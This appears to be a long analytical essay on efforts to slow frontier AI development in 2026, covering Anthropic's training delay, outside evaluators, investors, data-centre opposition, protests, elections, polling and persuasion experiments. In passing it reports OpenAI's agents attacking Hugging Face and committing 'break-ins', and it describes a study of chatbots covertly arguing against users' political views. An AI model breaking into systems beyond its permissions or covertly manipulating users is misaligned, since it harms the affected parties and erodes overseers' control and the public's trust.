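In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI also announced agreements to let in four outside groups that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The announcement followed Anthropic's commitment by about two months, as you would expect in a race to the top. But OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a White House accord had encouraged similar steps.

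### Too small a step, or as much as one company can do

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but thought the driver should stop. After the November essay, he changed his estimate of the proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

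Häggström mainly criticises the 14-day wait. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so six waits would add 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic, and the AI Futures Project's simulation supports him, since in it the same wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days. Anthropic calls the wait a first small step.

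Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants for the whole industry until its rivals do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

Amodei has three reasons for refusing a full pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. He does not say what evidence would convince it of that, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping that promise.

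The case for continuing rests on what would happen if Anthropic stopped and others didn't. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates it with an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic races, and 60 per cent if only its rivals do. On those numbers, stopping alone looks worse than racing, but it could also persuade others to stop. If a general slowdown raised the chance of success to 95 per cent, stopping for good would be the better choice whenever the chance that others followed was above about 57 per cent. For a conditional pause of the kind Irving describes, that threshold could be much lower. If others didn't follow and Anthropic resumed after a few weeks with a 78 per cent chance of success, the threshold would be about 12 per cent.

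These percentages are invented, but they show that the argument against stopping forever is much weaker when applied to a short pause that ends if nobody else pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay is close to such a pause, but the company has not made resuming depend on what its rivals do.

Anthropic's directors answer to more than one group, including a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can override the company on safety and even delay or stop a model's release, according to *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026). But the trustees have no authority over daily decisions, and one former employee doubted that they had any meaningful power. The trustees would show that they have such power if they ever stopped a release against the managers' wishes.

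### Businesses that could make restraint easier

An entrepreneur who wants to slow frontier AI can start an evaluation firm instead of a frontier AI company. Evaluation firms can give governments and managers evidence for slowing down, as METR's investigation at OpenAI did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. An audit slows development directly only if the company must pass it before proceeding. Good tests can also speed up capabilities by showing developers what to improve. An auditor who depends on a company for fees or access has a reason to be lenient.

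Makers of verification hardware could sell chips that report where they are or what they are doing. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within about 300 kilometres of the sender. This could reveal that a smuggler had moved the chip to another continent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, developed software of this kind in 2025. A chip's location does not show whether it is serving customers or training a new model, so enforcing a cap on research compute would also require checking what the chips are doing.

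Insurers could make risky behaviour more expensive. If a company has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, a fair annual premium is $10 million, and a safeguard that halves the chance saves $5 million a year. That saving would be negligible for a company worth about $1 trillion. Premiums would matter more if courts made AI companies pay for much larger losses. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, and in 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies.

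Defensive technology, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, makes each level of AI capability less dangerous without slowing frontier development, so society needs less delay to be equally safe. Vitalik Buterin has promoted this approach since 2023. However, defenders often rely on the newest general models, and what they pay for them helps fund the next ones.

Narrow AI could provide some of the benefits people cite as reasons to hurry. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps scientists look for drugs, but it can't do AI research. Success with such systems would weaken the argument that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. Narrow systems also compete with frontier AI for staff and chips, though a frontier company can build both, as Google DeepMind does. Some narrow systems speed up the race, for instance by helping engineers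 design better AI chips.

None of these businesses has had a measured effect on the speed of frontier AI. Evaluation comes closest, because Amodei cited METR's findings as a reason to change Anthropic's policy. The others mostly prepare for rules that don't yet exist, and a start-up can go bankrupt before those rules create a market for its product.

### How much money investors could withhold

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, by figures that Fortune reported in October. Much of it is for AI. To see what withholding money might achieve, suppose that the compute for frontier research falls by the same percentage as this spending and that nobody replaces the missing money. If a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, as in the AI Futures Project's simulation, smaller cuts have these effects:

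| Money withheld | Share of the $740 billion | Delay to a milestone a year away |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | About 9 hours |
| $10 billion | 1.4% | About 4 days |
| $107 billion, as much as Anthropic raised in November | 14.5% | About 7 weeks |

Even these delays are probably overestimates, because other investors would supply some of the money. The four companies also pay for much of their building from their own profits, which outside investors can't withhold.

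Safety-minded investors had far more influence when Anthropic was small. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety, led its $124 million funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder supported effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money), supplied $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022. If they had refused, Anthropic might have grown more slowly or turned to Google sooner. They invested because they hoped a careful company would make AI safer, so their money helped fund the race to the top instead of slowing it.

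That influence has mostly gone. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is about 150 times what the two early rounds raised together. Its largest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and well-known venture capital firms (Shultz, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, 2026).

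The same money can achieve more if it pays for something scarce. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. That is less than 0.1% of the four companies' planned spending, but it is a very large sum for a campaigning organisation. The institute later published the 2023 pause letter.

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger writes in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* (Continuations) that he and his wife struggled to find safety research to fund. They wanted someone to build good values into models during pretraining, but in their first year of looking they found nobody who was excited about the idea. They now plan to support a group that has since published promising early results. They had held off signing calls for a pause because they hoped safety research would keep up with capabilities, and signed once they saw that capabilities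 had moved far ahead.

### The fall in AI shares

In autumn 2026 investors withdrew money from AI shares, though mostly not out of concern for safety. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, and the main index of chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

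So far there is no clear case of the fall in share prices slowing a frontier project. Two weeks after the Nasdaq's one-day drop, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. Its market value then fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to nearly $1 trillion nine days later, but it kept the money it had raised. At the lower price, it would have to sell more of the company to raise more money. Raising $81 billion would take 5.4 per cent of the company at a value of $1.5 trillion, but 8.1 per cent at $1 trillion. Staff who are partly paid in shares may also become harder to keep.

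Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have thought that better security made the company more valuable, or that it would lose few sales from the delay. Unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price. One day's trading isn't enough to separate these explanations, but the rise weakens the excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

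A longer fall in share prices could have more effect. Before shares fell, companies had already ordered many of the chips and buildings they are now adding, and by late October the largest technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than they took in, which makes them more dependent on lenders. If lenders also lost confidence, the first projects affected would probably be data centres planned for 2027 and later. Disrupting those might come too late to affect an intelligence explosion on the AI Futures Project's dates.

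## Protests, campaigns and elections

Campaigners don't own chips or employ researchers, so they can slow AI only through governments or through the people who do. Some ask company heads to stop, some ask legislators to make them stop, and others try to block the data centres that AI needs. Only the opponents of data centres had clearly stopped anything by December 2026.

### What the campaigns ask for

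PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups founded in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the most dangerous AI development until people know how to do it safely. It holds marches and street stalls to make asking for a pause seem normal, and trains volunteers to lobby their representatives and keep following up. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The marchers asked the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules.

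ControlAI, a non-profit in London, relies on lobbying. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and help voters write to them. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but most of them have no power to make the government act.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, so a politician of either American party can support it without seeming to join the other side. No frontier company accepted the prohibition. A year later, OpenAI's leaders proposed restricting superintelligence but not banning it.

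StopAI wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law and accepting the penalty. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, hoping the arrests and trials would draw attention to the danger.

### Marches, hunger strikes and arrests

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, calling on the company's managers, directors and employees "to immediately stop their reckless actions" (San Francisco Standard, 2025). Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London with a narrower demand. He wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

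Reichstadter went without food for about a month and Trazzi for about a week. Anthropic kept training models, and Hassabis made no promise. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. His answer was weaker than a pledge, and there is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted it.

Trazzi's demand became the basis of a campaign called Stop the AI Race. Nearly 200 people joined its march in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). On 11 July hundreds walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) describes the demand in *Report from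 the march to Stop the AI Race*: the head of every major AI company must commit to pausing if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly" does so. Sloan admired this demand but would not have joined a march against AI in general.

A company that makes this promise gives up nothing unless its rivals stop too. If it refuses, it can no longer say that rivals are its only reason for continuing. But the word "credibly" raises the verification problem again, and someone has to decide which laboratories count as major. Amodei's offer to adopt a longer waiting period once rivals do is similar but weaker, because it would only slow development.

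The "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October targeted Congress, which has not passed a freeze. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, organised by Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part, though some rallies may have been much larger.

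The Nuclear Freeze rally of 1982 was more than 3,000 times as large as the London march.

Fewer people have risked arrest. On 10 August police ended a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office by 13 students (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). The same month Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old StopAI protester who had helped lock OpenAI's doors, began a 14-day jail sentence (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) also describes her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Blocking an office door can delay staff for a few hours, but it does not interrupt training runs in distant data centres.

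OpenAI did react to public anger over a different issue. In early March 2026 it replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier of AI, and demonstrators protested. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to seek more safeguards after its first attempt "failed to reassure the public". Renegotiating the contract would cost the company far less than pausing its main business.

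### Stopping data centres

A data center developer needs land, electricity and permits, so a local council can block planned compute without having to persuade an AI company. Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

The published totals differ because their sources count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as cancellations. Its figures for other periods appear in Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives a lower count from the firm Relae.

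| Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion | Heatmap |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

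Heatmap puts cancellations from July to September at $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. That is probably still too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

Relae's count shows how local opposition works. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

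Some campaigns lost or came too late. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. Katzenberger (2026) reports in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* that voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on data centres in April by roughly two to one. The limits apply only to future projects, and the city already had a campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle.

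### How much capacity is at stake

The dollar totals are hard to convert into computing capacity. According to Ballotpedia (2026), the Port Washington campus would cost $15 billion and need about 3.5 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, which is about $4 billion per GW. A proposal for Janesville, in the same state, would cost $10 billion per GW. At those prices, the $260 billion of cancelled projects would have used between 26 and 61 GW. But chips cost several times as much as the buildings that house them. If the announced sums included chips, the total would be only about 5 GW, based on a common industry estimate of $50 billion per GW.

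Forecasts of national demand also vary widely. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites a forecast of 106 GW by 2035, while S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) gives 167 GW by 2030. The 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, less than 5 per cent of the lower forecast. For 2026 the share could be from 5 per cent to more than half, and some of those projects might never have opened anyway.

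The day after the November elections, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned American data-centre expansion, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). New York already has a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres. Maine's legislature passed one that would have lasted until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it (MultiState, 2026).

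Opposition is only one cause of data center delays. In February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 GW of capacity due to open in 2026 to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the reasons. People may therefore credit a protest with stopping a project that could not have found enough electricity anyway.

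Developers can also build elsewhere, and a count of cancellations doesn't show whether they later did. Nvidia plans to fit out old telephone buildings to get around the opposition, according to a headline in The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*. Other developers could build abroad, although TechSpot reports similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

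If opposition left frontier companies with 20 per cent less research compute than planned, a milestone a year away would come about ten weeks late, by the earlier calculation for withheld investment. If the companies replaced three quarters of the lost compute elsewhere, the shortage would shrink to 5 per cent and the delay to about two weeks. They could reduce the delay further by serving fewer customers to free compute for research.

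Timing limits the effect too. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so one due to break ground in September 2026 would open between September 2027 and March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated AI research by then, or to be close to it. If that forecast is right, cancelling the data centre would hardly delay the start of an explosion, though it could still slow the explosion if progress came to depend on new chips. If full automation is more than ten years away, as Erdil expects, opponents have much more time to reduce the supply of compute, but developers also have more time to find other sites.

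### The November ballot measures

CNBC counted 41 local measures about data centres on ballots in ten US states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

The measures varied in force. Ohio had 21, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The Port Washington campus would use 140 times that much. Some Illinois measures were only advisory. Janesville's voters required the city to ask them before approving a project worth more than $450 million on the proposed site, so the 800-megawatt campus there could still go ahead. The most lopsided result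 had come earlier in the year, when 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Few of these voters were trying to prevent an intelligence explosion. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to utility costs and pollution. These concerns united people who may disagree about other AI issues. A developer could address many of the concerns by paying for new power lines and using less water, but the finished data centre could still speed up AI research.

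The two movements do overlap. At the October rally outside OpenAI, some people carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

### What the campaign money bought

Groups on both sides of the AI policy debate also spent heavily on candidates through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

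AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted tighter rules. The industry figure may be too low, because Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

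The most expensive race was a June Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores but didn't get a nominee who opposed regulation.

In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Its wins came mostly in safe seats. White (2026) found the same pattern in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, which also covers the cryptocurrency industry's spending.

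Two groups that wanted to make taking AI money a political liability, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, did better. All ten candidates they opposed lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted. But nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Public First supported candidates from both parties, so its results help separate the effect of money from that of party. Gage lists four Democrats it backed, who all won, and five Republicans, of whom four lost. If its money had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. The districts differed in other ways, but party seems to have mattered much more than money.

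Hashim concluded that AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. However, Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but a voter can say that about several issues and might have chosen the same candidate anyway.

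The result may influence policy even if AI didn't cause it, because politicians act on what they think voters want. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

### Which links are documented

If protests caused companies or governments to act, managers or lawmakers would probably mention the protests, or at least act soon afterwards without another obvious reason.

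| Earlier event | Later event | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike at DeepMind, September 2025 | Hassabis favours a universal pause, January 2026 | Sequence only |
| Anger at OpenAI's Pentagon contract, early March 2026 | OpenAI seeks more safeguards, March | Reported, but about military use |
| San Francisco march, 11 July | Staff letter on pacing, 28 July | Sequence only; OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins in between |
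| OpenAI agents' break-ins, disclosed 21 July | State lawmakers and Amodei call for pacing, September | Documented; both cited the agents' behaviour |
| Local opposition, July–September | 16 cancelled data centres | Documented for the 11 that local governments stopped |
| "Freeze AI Now" rallies, 20 October | Anthropic announces its training delay, 30 November | Sequence only |
| Elections, 3 November | Trahan calls for AI laws, 1 December | Documented; she cites the vote |

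The elections may also have affected markets. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) attributes that week's fall in technology shares to fears of slower data centre construction, though Reuters gave this as only one of the causes.

No company is known to have slowed frontier research because of a march, a hunger strike or a blockade. In February 2026, the month of the London march, Anthropic dropped its pledge about guaranteeing safeguards.

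Protests could still have worked indirectly. Employees walk past the protesters outside their offices, and some may have found it easier to sign the July letter because others were already publicly asking for a pause. But the letter also followed months of rapid progress and news of the break-ins. Interviews with the signatories could show whether the protests influenced them, though people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

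## Experiments and surveys on what changes minds

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for campaigners, persuading people of that matters less than making them care enough to vote on it. But researchers have measured opinions far more often than actions.

### Opinions on speed and danger

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI development in the United States was too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was too fast, at 76 per cent compared with 54 per cent.

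In February 63 per cent had given the same answer, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew let people say that they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did. The similar figures therefore may not mean that the summer's break-ins by AI agents changed few minds. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew's own October survey of 5,273 adults found more people worried about the speed of AI's advance than before.

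Answers about human survival depend heavily on the wording. In September Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 per cent of adults were concerned, 38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat. YouGov asked about the danger from technology in general and got a much lower figure. Two other polls asked how possible or likely a catastrophe was. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises one, by Politico, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) presents the other.

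| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Goddard |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |

Most Americans take the danger seriously, but far fewer expect it to happen. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. A campaign against runaway self-improvement can't assume that everyone who fears AI is worried about this risk.

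General attitudes are more consistent. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with random samples and left out polls that anyone can join. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021. Another 37 per cent chose the middle answer, and surveys without a middle answer tend to find more people on both sides.

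If a slowdown needs other countries' cooperation, it faces different public opinion there. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### Slowing down or staying ahead of China

Polls that ask only whether AI is moving too fast don't mention the possible downsides of slowing it, but some polls do. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead, and a majority chose the rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

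Politico's September poll asked more directly about slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Respondents were split on whether to accept that risk, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A voter can favour being "careful" and "stricter rules" while expecting America to keep its lead, so the Politico result is probably the better guide to how people would react to a pause once opponents began campaigning against it.

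Many Americans want both AI safety and American leadership in AI. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans and independents favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security, while 79 per cent of all adults thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar result from a survey of 2,000 people. When AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, about eight in ten people rated human control of AI as extremely or very important, while about half said the same of innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

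Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that supporters of both parties are also more likely to think that China already leads than that America does. Someone who believes this might want America to hurry, or might feel that it has no lead to lose by slowing down.

### How much voters care

Jain's figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 27 per cent thought extinction from AI likely. About 2 per cent did both, so nearly all of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and most of those who ranked AI highly must have had reasons other than expecting extinction.

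The poll came before the summer's break-ins and the election campaign. NBC's exit poll in November suggested that many more voters cared, but it let them call any number of issues important. The earlier poll's limit of two forced people to choose, as an election does.

Data centres seem to provoke stronger feelings than the speed of AI research does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49 per cent opposed a new data centre in their area, including 31 per cent who strongly opposed it. This opposition helps explain why local campaigns have stopped more than national campaigns have.

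Labow reports that 23 per cent of the public trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. A campaign can therefore still recruit politicians from both parties, but neither yet has much of a reputation on the issue to protect.

### What AI researchers say

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the 2023 one described earlier, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster. The survey predates today's AI agents.

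The interview study mentioned earlier, from August and September 2025, is more recent but covers only 25 people. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Like the public, they still disagreed about limits and split on whether governments should set red lines, though almost all favoured more openness.

### What a conversation can do

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. A control group chatted about something else. Champion debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chats did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved it 5.9 points less than the AI did.

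The AI won by supplying more information. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it lost its advantage over the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. According to the LSE, another study, of nearly 77,000 people, also found that arguments dense with facts persuaded best and tended to be less accurate. A safety group that copied this method could win arguments with false claims and lose its credibility later.

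Participants could also donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A campaign that relies on conversations would do best to hold them shortly before a vote or keep repeating them.

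AI companies could use their own products to argue against restrictions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot with 3,160 voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

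The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the policy. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw it mention the policy. On these figures, a campaign that had a single open conversation with one voter in twenty would shift overall opinion about as much as a chatbot that covertly tried to persuade everyone for eight weeks. This assumes that ordinary voters would react like paid volunteers. Many would also refuse to have the conversation.

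The industry probably can't talk the public out of its worries without being noticed, but it could argue its case openly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Campaigners can use the same chatbots, but the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

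Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested warnings about AI itself in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants saw headlines about AI destroying humanity, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Campaigners can therefore raise both kinds of risk without one distracting from the other, at least in the short term. The experiments did not test whether anyone would spend time campaigning or change their vote.

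### Rallies, rain and votes

Comparing places with large and small protests can mislead, because protests may be larger where more people already agreed with them. Andreas Madestam and three other economists used rainfall to avoid this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away from some of them. The economists compared places where it rained with places that had the same chance of rain but stayed dry.

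The dry places later had stronger local movements and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. The estimates imply roughly 7 to 14 extra Republican votes for each extra protester. If AI rallies worked equally well, the roughly 1,200 people who may have joined October's "Freeze AI Now" rallies would have changed about 8,000 to 17,000 votes, or a few hundred in each of 50 cities. That could decide a close council election but would seldom decide a seat in Congress.

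AI protests may well have less effect than the Tea Party's did. One major party was ready to adopt the Tea Party's demands, while people who want to slow AI are spread across both parties. The first Tea Party rallies also helped build local groups that kept working until the election 18 months later. AI could automate its own research in less time than that, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

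Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. Those protests probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to help elect Richard Nixon. News coverage focused on civil rights when protests were peaceful, and on crime and disorder when protesters were violent.

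This is good evidence that violence can backfire, but weaker evidence that peaceful AI marches will succeed, because civil rights marchers gained the most attention when police or mobs attacked them. Protesters outside OpenAI's offices have not faced such attacks, so they need another way to make news.

### Radical and moderate groups

StopAI blocks doors while PauseAI holds legal marches, and the more disruptive group could help or harm the other. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this kind of effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about two groups in the animal rights or climate movement. The first was moderate, and the second was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the first group more, because it seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics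 did not have this effect.

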